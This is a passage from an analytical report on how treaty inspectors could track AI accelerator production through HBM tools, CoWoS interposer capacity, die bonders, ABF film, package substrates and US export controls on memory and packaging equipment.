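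It is unclear whether Japanese companies still supply the via tools. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT's HBM capacity to grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to about 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 55,000 by the end of 2027. CXMT must therefore already have via tools or expect to get them, but they could come from its 2024 stockpile, new Japanese deliveries or Chinese toolmakers. Lin reports that one Chinese toolmaker, Naura, offers deep etching, deposition and plating equipment for HBM.

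The growth expected in 2026 would require only about five more etchers at the speed assumed above, or nine at half that speed. A stockpile could easily contain that many, so an inspector could not conclude that CXMT's HBM capacity had stopped growing even if Tokyo Electron's ledger showed no deliveries to CXMT in 2026. The inspector would also need the earlier ledgers, including those of Lam and Applied Materials, and a way to find out which machines CXMT had installed.

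## Silicon interposers and the lines that make them

The etching, plating and grinding tools that prepare HBM wafers can also make silicon interposers, which carry signals between an accelerator's logic dies and its memory stacks. The wiring on an interposer is coarser than the wiring on modern chips, so many more fabs can make interposers than can make the logic dies. At this stage, an inspector could count interposer wafers, the machines that attach dies to them, or the finished packages.

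### Why an old fab can make an interposer

A silicon interposer starts as a blank 300-millimetre wafer. The manufacturer etches vias partway through it and fills them with copper, much as a memory maker does for HBM. The manufacturer then covers the surface with oxide, cuts trenches in the oxide, fills them with copper and polishes off the excess, repeating these steps to build several layers of wiring. Some interposers also have deep trenches that act as capacitors and keep the voltage steady when the logic dies suddenly draw more current.

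An interposer usually has no transistors, so nothing on it has to be very small. *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package*, by Hu, Liang and colleagues, describes wires as narrow as 0.8 micrometres, tens of times wider than the finest wires on a logic die. Lithography machines from the 1990s can print lines of that width. Lin reports that CoWoS production lines don't need EUV machines, which cost more than $150 million each, so new capacity is relatively cheap.

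The first commercial example already used an older process. *Emulating a large memory with a collection of small ones* (2012) describes how Xilinx, an American chip designer, joined four 28 nm dies on a 776-square-millimetre interposer made at 65 nm. A die that large would have been expensive at 28 nm, but the 65 nm process was mature enough to give high yields. Research groups can also make interposers. *Development of silicon interposer* (2022) describes a prototype 100 millimetres square that a physics project built for a radiation detector. It is larger than the interposer in any current accelerator, though its wiring was presumably much coarser.

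TSMC itself now plans to use an older fab for interposers. In October 2026, GlobalFoundries, an American foundry that stopped developing leading-edge processes in 2018, agreed to make them for TSMC in New York State under a five-year, $2 billion contract. GlobalFoundries expects volume production to begin in the first half of 2028.

China has plenty of fabs of this kind. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026. If each needed a 2,500-square-millimetre interposer and each wafer supplied 20 of them, Huawei would need 75,000 wafers a year, or about 6,250 a month. SMIC's total capacity is equivalent to about 490,000 12-inch wafers a month, so the interposers would use just over 1% of it. An inspector could not detect that production from SMIC's lithography machines or its total output. The deep etchers and via plating tools would be a better lead, but image sensor makers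 also own deep etchers.

### Attaching dies to the interposer

The solder bumps that join the logic dies and HBM stacks to the interposer are 30 to 60 micrometres apart. *CATCH* (2025) explains that they can be that close because the interposer and the dies are both silicon and expand at the same rate when heated. If the interposer expanded more than the dies, the heat would strain the joints.

Once resin fills the gaps beneath the dies, the manufacturer moulds more resin around them and grinds the back of the wafer to expose the vias. It then adds larger solder bumps there, which will connect each assembly to its package substrate.

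SemiAnalysis' *AI Expansion* notes that the dies and resin may make the thinned wafer stiff enough to handle without a carrier. An interposer line might therefore need fewer temporary bonders than an HBM line, or none. An inspector who expected every interposer line to buy temporary bonders could miss a line that didn't.

### Replacing the silicon sheet with bridges

A single lithography exposure covers an area called a reticle, about 858 square millimetres. TSMC makes larger interposers by stitching, which means printing neighbouring areas with different masks so that the wires meet at the borders. Hu and colleagues, TSMC engineers, say the company reached about 2,500 square millimetres with four masks. Using more masks would slow production considerably, and the wires are hard to align at the borders.

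Defects are the other obstacle. If random flaws occur on average once in every 5,000 square millimetres of wiring, the chance that an interposer of area *A* has none is e^(−A/5,000). That is about 61% for an interposer of 2,500 square millimetres and 39% for one of 5.5 reticles, compared with 99% for a piece of silicon measuring 50 square millimetres.

TSMC's solution is CoWoS-L, which it uses for Blackwell. This version has silicon bridges only where dies need dense connections, whereas the older CoWoS-S has a continuous sheet of silicon. The manufacturer tests the bridges, discards the bad ones and places the rest on a carrier wafer among upright copper posts. It fills the spaces with moulding compound, polishes the surface flat and adds a layer of coarser wiring on each side. The result is a round sheet the size of an ordinary wafer, but mostly resin.

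| | CoWoS-S | CoWoS-L |
|---|---|---|
| Layer under the dies | One piece of silicon | Silicon bridges in moulding compound |
| Size | Up to 3.3 reticles | In production from 3.5 reticles upwards |
| Nvidia accelerators | A100, Hopper | Blackwell, Rubin and, in 2027, Rubin Ultra |

The sizes come from TSMC's *CoWoS*, which also recommends a version with organic wiring for large packages. TechInsights took apart an accelerator from a working server and confirmed that it uses bridges, as described in *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Hopper uses CoWoS-S, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shifts to CoWoS-L packaging for Blackwell GPU production ramp-up*. Lin reports that Rubin Ultra will continue with CoWoS-L, which implies that Rubin uses it too.

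Huang also said that TSMC would convert CoWoS-S capacity to CoWoS-L. An inspector therefore can't assume that a line built for one version still makes that version.

The change to bridges makes interposer silicon a much worse guide to how many accelerators a country is making. Hu and colleagues built a test package with more than ten bridges. A package with 12 bridges of 50 square millimetres each would need 600 square millimetres of silicon, compared with about 4,700 for a continuous sheet of 5.5 reticles. A country could then make the same number of accelerators with roughly an eighth as much interposer silicon. Bridges are also less specific to one kind of chip. TSMC says that one bridge design can serve several products, and *Wafer-scale Computing* (2023) lists Intel and Apple among the companies that have developed chips with bridges.

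### How many wafers TSMC can package

TSMC publishes growth rates for CoWoS, but the monthly figures come from suppliers, investors and the press. Those for 2024 and 2025 come from the Taiwanese site MoneyDJ, as quoted on TechPowerUp, and from Nenni's *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*. Early forecasts for 2026 include one from the newspaper Commercial Times, cited in TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024), and one from DIGITIMES.

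More recent estimates are higher. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) cites Economic Daily News, and AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) cites the Taiwanese site TechNews. The most recent estimate, from October, is in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

| Period | TSMC's CoWoS capacity, wafers a month | Who estimates it |
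|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | MoneyDJ; Nenni gives the same range |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Nenni |
| 2025 | 80,000 | MoneyDJ |
| 2026 | 90,000–110,000 | Nenni |
| End of 2026 | 90,000 | Commercial Times, in December 2024 |
| End of 2026 | 88,000 | DIGITIMES |
| 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | Economic Daily News, in June 2026 |
| End of 2026 | 130,000 | TechNews, in September 2026 |
| 2026 | More than 106,000 | Industry estimates cited by TrendForce, in October 2026 |

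Some of the disagreement among the 2026 estimates may come from comparing a yearly average with a year-end figure. If capacity rose steadily from 80,000 wafers a month to 130,000 during the year, the average would be 105,000, close to the October estimate. Lin reports that investors expect about 1.3 million "units" in 2026. If these are wafers, that is about 108,000 a month. The forecasts of around 90,000 for the end of the year now look too low, because TSMC has expanded faster than expected.

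TSMC's forecast growth rate is a rough check on the longer trend. In May 2026 the company forecast that capacity would grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, or about 19-fold in total. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports market talk of at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027. At the forecast growth rate, that would imply about 10,600 a month in 2022, which is consistent with Nenni's estimate of 13,000 to 16,000 for 2023.

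Firms other than TSMC appear to have more than a quarter of the world's capacity. According to Economic Daily News, TSMC's packaging partners would add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, which would give them a share of 26% to 33%. DIGITIMES gives different volumes but a similar share. It forecasts a world total of 1.313 million wafers for the year, including processes similar to CoWoS, and its figures for TSMC imply an average of about 79,000 a month, which leaves 28% for everyone else.

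Koopmanschap and Barten's case for tracking every new chip rests partly on TSMC's dominance of CoWoS. TSMC is still far ahead, but inspectors who watched only its plants could miss more than a quarter of the packaging. It is unclear how much of the partners' capacity covers the whole process. Some partners may only mount finished assemblies on substrates, in which case most of the dies would still pass through TSMC's plants.

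TSMC's own plants would be fairly easy to cover. The company has five packaging and test sites, all in Taiwan, according to DonanımHaber's *TSMC talebe yetişemiyor*. Logic wafers from its Arizona fab still have to be flown to Taiwan for packaging, as TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* reports. But TSMC plans to offer CoWoS in Arizona before 2029, and Amkor, an American packaging contractor, intends to open a plant there in early 2028.

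Most of what these lines produce is relevant to an agreement on AI. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity by value in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. A new CoWoS line is much stronger evidence of accelerator production than a new lithography machine is. That evidence may be getting weaker, though, because AMD's new server CPU, Venice, also uses CoWoS.

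An inspector with access to equipment orders would see this capacity coming at least half a year before the new line started work. Chen puts the wait for packaging equipment at seven to nine months or more, while the October report says it has grown from between three and six months to as much as eight.

### Larger packages, fewer per wafer

TSMC's customers keep asking for larger packages. TSMC (2026) expects the 14-reticle packages it plans for 2028 to hold about ten large logic dies and 20 HBM stacks. *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* (Tom's Hardware) lists an intermediate size of 9.5 reticles in 2027.

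Dividing the area of a 300-millimetre wafer by the area of a package gives an upper limit on how many packages the wafer can hold. The real number is lower because packages are rectangular and wafers are round. The last column below is a geometric estimate for square packages in straight rows, before losses to defects.

| Package size | Start of production | Limit by area | Square packages that fit |
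|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 reticles | 2024 | 23 | 17 |
| 5.5 reticles | 2026 | About 15 | 10 |
| 9.5 reticles | 2027, planned | 8 | 5 |
| 14 reticles | 2028, planned | 5 | 3 |

A wafer would fit four oblong packages of 14 reticles but only three square ones. The count also depends on how a reticle is defined. Hu and colleagues use 830 square millimetres, the usable part of the exposure, which would raise the limit set by area alone from five of the largest packages per wafer to six.

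Package output can fall even as wafer output grows, because fewer large packages fit on each wafer. TechNews expects TSMC's capacity to double from 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 in 2028. If every wafer held ten packages in 2026 and three in 2028, output would drop from 1.3 million packages a month to 780,000. But the total area of those packages would rise by about half, and the accelerators would probably have more computing power in total. TSMC will make many sizes at once, so an inspector would need to know the mix at each plant.

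Nvidia's figures suggest how far off an estimate of accelerators based on wafer counts can be. In *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*, Zuhair cites a report that the company had booked 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of 5.9 million accelerators works out to about seven per wafer, though ten would fit even if every package measured 5.5 reticles. An inspector who multiplied the midpoint of the booking by ten would get 8.25 million accelerators, 40% more than Epoch AI's estimate. Some of the wafers may be for other products or for accelerators finished in 2027, and either the booking figure or Epoch AI's estimate could be wrong.

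Capacity may also stop being counted in wafers. TSMC plans to test a process on rectangular panels from mid-2027, and anyone comparing capacity before and after the change would have to convert panels into area.

### Bonders that attach dies to interposers

Bonders for this step handle fewer and larger pieces than bonders that stack HBM. Hanmi showed two models, the 2.5D TC Bonder 40 and the 2.5D TC Bonder 120, at SEMICON China in Shanghai in March 2026. In the industry, "2.5D" refers to packages with dies side by side on an interposer. According to ZDNet Korea, the 40 attaches dies of up to 40 by 40 millimetres, large enough for any logic die printed in one exposure. The 120 works with larger interposers and can bond to wafers or substrates. If its name also refers to a size in millimetres, it could handle a square package of 14 reticles, about 110 millimetres wide.

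Hanmi said that Chinese and Taiwanese foundries had recently requested the equipment and that it would soon supply them. It did not name the foundries. A delivery to a Chinese foundry would be a useful lead for an inspector, who could ask where the machine was and what dies it was attaching. However, Hanmi has an interest in advertising demand, and the requests may not lead to sales.

In June Hanmi also launched the FC Bonder 3.5, a flip-chip bonder for foundries and packaging contractors (Wang, 2026, *Hanmi targets advanced packaging market with FC Bonder 3.5*). Flip-chip bonders are a common type of machine that turns a die face down and places it on its contacts. The manufacturer can then melt the solder in an oven instead of heating each die under pressure. Because Hanmi sells both types for AI packaging, a register of TC bonders alone could miss some of the machines that attach dies,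 but a register of every flip-chip bonder would include a great many machines that package ordinary chips.

A few of these machines could support a lot of production. Assembling a Blackwell accelerator takes only ten placements on the interposer, compared with 96 to build its eight memory stacks if each has twelve dies. Even if the careful handling that large dies need limited an attachment bonder to 100 placements an hour, it could complete 70,000 accelerators in a year of 7,000 working hours. Eight such machines could complete more than half a million.

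CoWoS-L requires more placements than CoWoS-S because the manufacturer also has to position the bridges. Hu and colleagues' test package had 11 dies and stacks on top and more than ten bridges below, so a plant that used the same kind of bonder for both would need roughly twice as many bonders for the same output. An inspector who applied the CoWoS-S figure would therefore overestimate the plant's output about twofold.

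### Which of them to count

Interposer wafers are the weakest measure for finding hidden production, because dozens of older fabs could print them and a line that uses bridges needs little silicon. They are more useful as evidence once an inspector has found them. Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US* explains that manufacturers generally design each silicon interposer for one processor, with connections for its logic dies and HBM stacks. An engineer could probably tell from the layout how many memory stacks the finished package would have. GlobalFoundries will make the interposers to order, so its production would also be easy to compare with TSMC's records.

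Attachment bonders are harder to avoid than any particular type of interposer, because every package with side-by-side dies needs some machine to place them. But a hidden plant would need few of these bonders, and it might be able to use general-purpose flip-chip bonders instead. A ledger of HBM bonders would usually be more informative, since stacking the memory takes nearly ten times as many placements as attachment does.

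At a declared plant, the best measure is the number of finished packages of each type. The inspector should also record the logic dies, memory stacks and area of each type, because a count alone would not distinguish a small accelerator from a 14-reticle one. Testing offers a partial check on the count. Blackwell reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as Hopper, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long. A plant that declared few accelerators but kept many testers busy would need to explain the discrepancy.

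Inspectors could also compare the number of wafers entering a plant with the number of packages leaving it. For CoWoS-L, they would count the moulded wafers, not the silicon used for bridges. Suppose a plant starts 10,000 wafers a month with ten packages on each. TSMC claims a yield above 98% for its 5.5-reticle packages, so the plant should finish at least 98,000 packages a month. If it declared 90,000, at least 8,000 would be unaccounted for.

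The comparison works less well at a plant with a poor or unstable yield. If inspectors knew only that the yield was between 70% and 80%, the same 10,000 wafers could produce from 70,000 to 80,000 packages, and the owner could divert thousands without an obvious shortfall. An agreement could require plants to keep their failed packages until an inspector had counted them. That would be cheap compared with the packages, and the owner would have to show inspectors a failed package for every missing accelerator.

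## ABF film and package substrates

Ajinomoto makes nearly all the insulating film (ABF) in the package substrates that connect accelerators to their circuit boards, so film production is almost as concentrated as EUV lithography. But film is a consumable, and each accelerator needs very little of it.

### Building a substrate one layer at a time

A substrate carries signals, delivers power and keeps the package rigid. According to Tom's Hardware's *The state of ABF substrates in data center silicon in 2026*, a substrate typically has a stiff core of glass-reinforced resin, with layers of copper wiring and insulating film on both sides.

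The film comes on a roll. According to Polymer Innovation Blog, it is a layer of resin 10 to 100 micrometres thick between a plastic carrier and a protective cover. The substrate maker presses the film onto the core in a vacuum and heats it in two steps. For one version of the film, *Polymers in Electronic Packaging* (Gotro, 2018) gives 100°C for the first step, when the resin softens and flows around the copper wires below, and 180°C for the second, when it hardens permanently.

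A laser then drills small holes through the film to the copper underneath. MKS's *Ajinomoto Build-Up Film® (ABF) ICP Applications* shows holes 50 and 60 micrometres wide. The manufacturer coats the surface and the holes with a thin seed layer of copper, masks everything except the planned wires, and plates more copper into the gaps. It then removes the mask, etches away the leftover seed layer, and presses on the next sheet of film.

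Accelerators need large substrates because they combine several logic dies and memory stacks in one package. The substrates need many layers because they have to route more signals and deliver much more power. An accelerator that draws 1,000 watts at about one volt needs roughly 1,000 amperes, which the substrate has to spread over a lot of copper.

Ibiden, a leading Japanese substrate maker, plans for substrates to grow in both size and layer count. The last column below multiplies each substrate's area by its number of film layers.

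| Year | Substrate size | Film layers, both sides | Film in each substrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 90 × 90 mm | 20 | 0.16 m² |
| 2028 | 110 × 110 mm | 24 | 0.29 m² |
| 2030 | 130 × 130 mm | 28 | 0.47 m² |

A processor on a 40-millimetre substrate with four film layers on each side needs 0.013 square metres of film, about a twelfth as much as the 2026 accelerator. Extra layers also increase scrap. If a manufacturer got each round of layers right 98% of the time, 92% of substrates would be free of defects after four rounds, but only 82% after ten.

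Large substrates are also hard to keep flat because their copper and resin expand more than the silicon does when packaging plants heat them to about 250°C during assembly. To limit the bending, manufacturers reinforce the core with T-glass, a low-expansion glass cloth. TrendForce's *Nittobo Reportedly Plans 2028 Next-Gen T-Glass* (2026) puts its expansion at 2.8 parts per million per degree, about a sixth of copper's.

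### Who supplies the film, the cloth and the substrates

| Product | Leading suppliers | Rivals and newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Build-up film | Ajinomoto (Japan) | Sekisui Chemical and Taiyo Ink (Japan), WaferChem (Taiwan), Huazheng, Newface and Hongchang (China) |
| Low-expansion glass cloth | Nittobo (Japan) | Taiwan Glass and Nan Ya Plastics (Taiwan), Asahi Kasei (Japan) |
| Finished substrates | Ibiden and Shinko (Japan), Unimicron (Taiwan) | Nan Ya PCB and Kinsus (Taiwan), AT&S (Austria), Samsung Electro-Mechanics and LG Innotek (South Korea), Shennan Circuits, Xingsen and Shenghong (China) |

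Ajinomoto claims more than 95% of the market for insulating film in high-performance chips, according to GII's *ABF(味之素增材膜)*. News reports usually repeat this figure without independently confirming it. QYResearch's *ABF(Ajinomoto Build-up Film)全球市場* gives an older estimate of about 98% and says that about 99% of the film comes from Japan. Ajinomoto's film plants are in Kawasaki and Gunma, and Lin reports that a third, in Gifu, should open in 2032.

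Nittobo has about 90% of the T-glass market. In UDN's *台玻：玻纖布缺貨到明年 今年高階產品產能翻倍*, the chairman of Taiwan Glass says Nittobo has just over half of the market for high-end cloth and his own company has about 40%. He is describing a broader market that also includes cloth designed for fast signals, where TrendForce puts Nittobo's share at 60–70%. He also has an interest in making his company look like a strong alternative.

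Nittobo's sales records would be less useful than Ajinomoto's. Nittobo sells its cloth to companies that press it with resin and copper foil into laminates, and those companies sell the laminates to substrate makers. An inspector would need the laminate makers' records to find out where the cloth went.

Tom's Hardware says that Unimicron, Ibiden and Shinko together make about three quarters of all substrates. Ibiden alone may have 70–80% of the market for AI chip substrates, according to industry estimates cited in *美 반도체 업계, AI 기판 日 의존 경계…삼성전기·LG이노텍 기회*. Japan could therefore provide most of the records for all three products, but not those of the Chinese substrate makers, which are the most likely suppliers to a hidden programme in China.

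### The shortages of 2025 and 2026

Glass cloth ran short first. Toyo Keizai's *〈基板向けガラスクロス〉独走する日東紡､当初の5G向け拡大は目算外れるも､生産能力増強がAI需要で大当たり* reported in August 2026 that the shortage had held back advanced chips for nearly three years. Nvidia had approached Nittobo, which makes the cloth, directly, although they are several steps apart in the supply chain. A source cited by Lin said that by that August, Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Amazon had booked most of Nittobo's premium cloth for the year.

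Nittobo plans to raise its T-glass capacity to 3.6 times the fiscal 2025 level by fiscal 2029 (Li, 2026, *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan*). Nan Ya Plastics may help sooner, as it says that by 2027 it will be able to make about 20% of the specialised fibre that Nittobo now produces (Tom's Hardware, *Glass cloth could be the next great AI shortage*).

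Finished substrates became scarce in 2026. Intel told American regulators that it could not fully meet demand for data-centre processors in the third quarter because it lacked substrates, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Substrate shortages emerge as AI chip market's new bottleneck*. Intel then signed two supply agreements worth $5.3 billion to $6.1 billion. Goldman Sachs expects the gap between supply and demand to widen from about 10% in late 2026 to 42% in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts critical chip packaging film supply to China by 30%*. New plants will take time, and Samsung Electro-Mechanics doesn't expect its new South Korean lines to begin mass production until September 2028.

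It is less clear whether the film itself is in short supply. Ajinomoto says it can meet demand through 2030, according to Digital Today's *Ajinomoto plans major capacity expansion as demand surges for ABF material*, but UDN's *ABF 載板長期結構性供不應求 台廠搶先擴日廠 Ibiden 也加碼大擴產* lists film among the materials limiting new substrate capacity. Ajinomoto has a reason to reassure customers, who might otherwise start testing rival films.

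A shortage could help inspectors, because suppliers have to decide how much each buyer gets and would notice a large order from an unfamiliar company. But it also encourages ordinary buyers to hoard, so an unusually large purchase might not mean the buyer was making more substrates.

### Accounting for a consumable

An auditor who has found a bonder can come back a year later and check that it is still there. By then, a substrate maker will have turned its film into products. Inspectors would therefore have to track quantities, much as nuclear inspectors do with uranium. For each substrate plant, they would check that

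film bought + opening stock − closing stock = film in finished substrates + waste

Inspectors would get the amount of film bought from Ajinomoto's ledger and could measure the stock themselves. They would calculate the film in finished substrates from the number of each type, its area and its number of layers. The waste would include trimmings from the edges of manufacturing panels and all the film in rejected substrates.

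Inspectors could next compare the number of substrates with the number of packages, as they would compare wafers with packages at a CoWoS plant. Each accelerator normally has one substrate, so the two counts can be compared directly. The packaging plant would have to show inspectors every substrate it had not shipped, either unused or in a failed package. The substrate maker and the packaging plant are usually different companies, so inspectors could check one company's records against the other's.

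Missing a roll of film does less lasting damage than missing a machine, because the roll supports only a fixed number of substrates, while a hidden bonder can stack memory for years. Film purchases are also better evidence of current activity, since a plant can own idle machines but has little reason to keep buying film it doesn't use. However, auditors would have to keep checking deliveries for as long as the agreement lasted.

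Inspectors would need the film deliveries in square metres, because if they measured output by revenue they could mistake price rises for growth in production. Ajinomoto's film sales grew by 25% in the year to March 2026, but 自由財經's *Palliser點火成功？* reports that the company had raised prices in early 2025. Ajinomoto raised them again, by about 30%, in the third quarter of 2026.

Quartr's *Ajinomoto (2802) Investor update summary* (2026) says that Ajinomoto makes the liquid resin itself and outsources the other steps. Inspectors would need to check its contractors too, since film could go missing before it entered Ajinomoto's sales ledger. The summary also says that Ajinomoto develops film for each customer, so an order for a grade developed for accelerator substrates would be a stronger lead than an order for film in general.

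### How little film a hidden programme would need

Ibiden's 2026 design contains 0.16 square metres of film. Assuming that 65% of the film a plant buys ends up in good substrates, the plant has to buy about 0.25 square metres per accelerator. The real percentage varies with panel size and yield. Ajinomoto produced about 2 million square metres a month in the second quarter of 2026, or 24 million a year.

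| Accelerators a year | Film needed | Share of Ajinomoto's output |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 25,000 m² | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 250,000 m² | 1% |
| 5.9 million (Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia in 2026) | 1.5 million m² | 6% |

A hidden programme making 100,000 accelerators a year would use about as much ABF film each year as Ajinomoto makes in nine hours. Even if the share of film that ends up in good substrates were half what this estimate assumes, the programme would need only 0.2% of Ajinomoto's annual production.

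ABF film also has many uses besides AI accelerators. About 70% of Ajinomoto's film goes into server and networking chips, including ordinary server processors and network switches, and the rest goes into products such as personal computers. An inspector who saw a Chinese substrate maker buy another 25,000 square metres would have no reason to suspect accelerators in particular.

Small errors in the accounts could hide the same amount. Suppose a plant buys a million square metres of film a year and inspectors can estimate its waste only to within 3% of its purchases. Up to 30,000 square metres, enough for 120,000 accelerators, could then go missing without raising suspicion. Inspectors could reduce this error by weighing scrap and examining rejected substrates, but they would have to do so at every large substrate plant.

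Finished substrates are better to count than film, because a large substrate with 20 film layers is a much less common product and its contacts have to match a particular package. An engineer could probably tell an accelerator substrate from one for a laptop processor by its size and number of layers alone, though some server processors and network switches also have large substrates. But substrate records are difficult to get, because a hidden programme could buy ordinary film from Japan and have a domestic company make the substrates.

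### Rival films and Chinese substitutes

Before changing film, a commercial manufacturer has to spend one to three years putting sample substrates through repeated heating and cooling, damp heat and electrical tests. Sekisui's films are the nearest foreign alternative, and Polymer Innovation Blog reports that one of them loses almost as little signal as one of Ajinomoto's better grades. Sekisui has only a few per cent of the market, so it might struggle to replace Ajinomoto for the whole industry, but it could easily make enough for a hidden programme.

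Li (2026), in *China's AI chip ambitions collide with Ajinomoto's 95% grip on ABF film*, writes that materials such as this film can be as hard for China to replace as lithography machines and advanced processors. That may be true for the Chinese chip industry as a whole. In August 2026 a Chinese outlet reported that Ajinomoto was cutting supply to mainland customers by 30%. Nobody has confirmed this, and even a 30% cut would have little effect on a small programme. If Chinese firms had been buying a tenth of Ajinomoto's output, 70% of their supply would still be enough for more than 6 million accelerators.

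China also has three films of its own in development or early production. The most mature is Huazheng's CBF, which has reportedly passed reliability tests in Huawei's Ascend systems. Huazheng's first line can make 3 million square metres a year and is reportedly running at full capacity. If each accelerator needs 0.25 square metres of film, a twentieth of that capacity would be enough for 600,000 accelerators a year.

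These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim in the same Tom's Hardware article that China makes less than 5% of the film it needs. If Huazheng sold 3 million square metres a year, China would need more than 60 million, two and a half times Ajinomoto's output. Huazheng may be selling much less than reported, or much of its film may go into products that the 5% figure leaves out.

The quality of Chinese film is a more serious limit than its quantity. According to Tom's Hardware, no Chinese film yet matches those used in substrates with the most layers. Newface, another Chinese supplier, has qualified its film only for products with fewer than nine layers. Huawei may not need so many layers, because its Ascend 910C reportedly connects two separate interposers through a simpler substrate, although this slows communication between the dies. A government building accelerators in secret could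 also skip some commercial tests and accept more failures.

### Stockpiles and shelf life

ABF film is cheap enough to stockpile. Ajinomoto's electronic materials business had sales of ¥100.7 billion in the year to March 2026, according to Lin. If nearly all of that came from film and output averaged 2 million square metres a month, the film cost about ¥4,200 a square metre. Enough film for a million accelerators would then have cost about $7 million before the latest price rise.

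The film would also be easy to hide. Film with a 30-micrometre resin layer is about 84 micrometres thick, including its carrier and cover. The 250,000 square metres needed for a million accelerators would therefore take up about 21 cubic metres if tightly rolled, less than the volume of a 20-foot shipping container.

Shelf life limits how long a government could keep such a stockpile, because the film already contains both the resin and its hardener. Gotro explains that manufacturers choose chemistry that needs high temperatures to react, so that the film stays usable at room temperature. The resin and hardener could still react slowly in storage, though cooling would delay this. A government could avoid the problem by using its oldest film in ordinary production and replacing it with new purchases. It could also stockpile finished substrates, in which the resin has already hardened, but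 it would first have to settle the accelerator's design.

### Glass cores

Resin-core substrates reportedly become too hard to keep flat above about 120 millimetres a side, and Ibiden's roadmap passes that size in 2030. Intel, Samsung and the South Korean-owned company Absolics are among those developing cores made from a solid sheet of glass. Glass is stiff, very flat and expands at nearly the same rate as silicon (SEMI and GNC, 2026). The Chinese display maker BOE signed a three-year agreement with the American glassmaker Corning in May 2026, but no Chinese glass-core project has reached mass production.

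A glass core would replace the resin core and the T-glass inside it, but manufacturers would still need Ajinomoto's insulating film for the wiring on either side. If large accelerators moved to glass cores, Nittobo's records would be much less useful to an inspector, who would need records from glass panel makers instead.

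## Export controls on memory and packaging tools since 2022

Since October 2022, companies have needed an American licence to sell China certain AI chips or the equipment for making them. These export controls are meant to deny China the equipment, while a treaty inspector would mainly want to know where it is. The two aims overlap because a company can't follow the controls without finding out who its customers are and what they plan to make. The controls are therefore the closest thing so far to a trial of supplier tracking.

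### From AI chips to memory

The first rules covered high-performance chips, tools for making advanced chips, and technical help from Americans. A second set, in October 2023, added more tools and adjusted the performance limits. It also included a warning to foundries that a chip with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors was probably a restricted accelerator. But companies could still sell HBM to China on its own.

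The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) closed this gap in December 2024. The rule restricts HBM with a bandwidth density (the amount of data a stack can move per second divided by the area it covers) above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. That limit is low enough to cover even HBM2, a generation that dates from 2016. An HBM2 stack moves about 256 gigabytes a second and covers roughly 92 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.8.

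The rule also changed the definition of advanced DRAM. The old definition depended on how fine the circuits were, so manufacturers could stack dies to fit more memory into the same area without the DRAM counting as advanced. DRAM now counts as advanced if its memory cells are smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres, or if it holds more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre of the area it covers. A stack of eight 16-gigabit dies covering 110 square millimetres holds about 1.16 gigabits per square millimetre, four times the limit. A stack of two would slightly exceed it. A packaging contractor that stacks ordinary DRAM might therefore count as a producer of advanced chips, even though it makes no wafers.

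The bureau's announcement listed tools for etching, deposition, lithography, ion implantation, annealing, measurement, inspection and cleaning. Etchers and deposition tools make through-silicon vias, so those entries matter most for HBM, but each applies only to machines that meet detailed technical criteria. The announcement did not mention bonders or grinders.

### How the rule reaches foreign toolmakers

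The bureau claims authority even over a bonder that a Singaporean company builds in Singapore, which American law would normally barely cover. It bases this claim on the chips inside the machine. A bonder needs chips to control its motors and cameras, and nearly every chip factory uses some American tools, so the bureau presumes that any chipmaking tool containing a chip depends on American technology. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* concludes that this reasoning applies to virtually every chipmaking tool in the world.

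The bureau applies this authority through two rules. One covers a short list of advanced tools going to any buyer in China. The other covers a much wider range of tools, but only for companies designated Footnote 5 on the Entity List, the bureau's list of restricted foreign organisations. The bureau added 140 entities to the list in December 2024, but only 16 entities, some of them already listed, received the Footnote 5 designation, according to Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*.

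Both rules have exemptions for countries with their own powers to control the tools. The exempt countries include Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and Austria, but not South Korea or Singapore, so the effect on bonder makers depends on where they export from.

| Exporting country | Bonder makers | Short list of tools, any Chinese buyer | Wider range of tools, Footnote 5 buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, Germany, Austria, Japan | Besi, SUSS, EV Group, Tokyo Electron | Exempt | Generally exempt |
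| South Korea | Hanmi, SEMES, Hanwha Semitech | Licence needed, unless South Korea has equivalent controls | Licence needed for one category of tools, with the same exception |
| Singapore | ASMPT | Licence needed, unless Singapore has equivalent controls | Licence needed for most tools |

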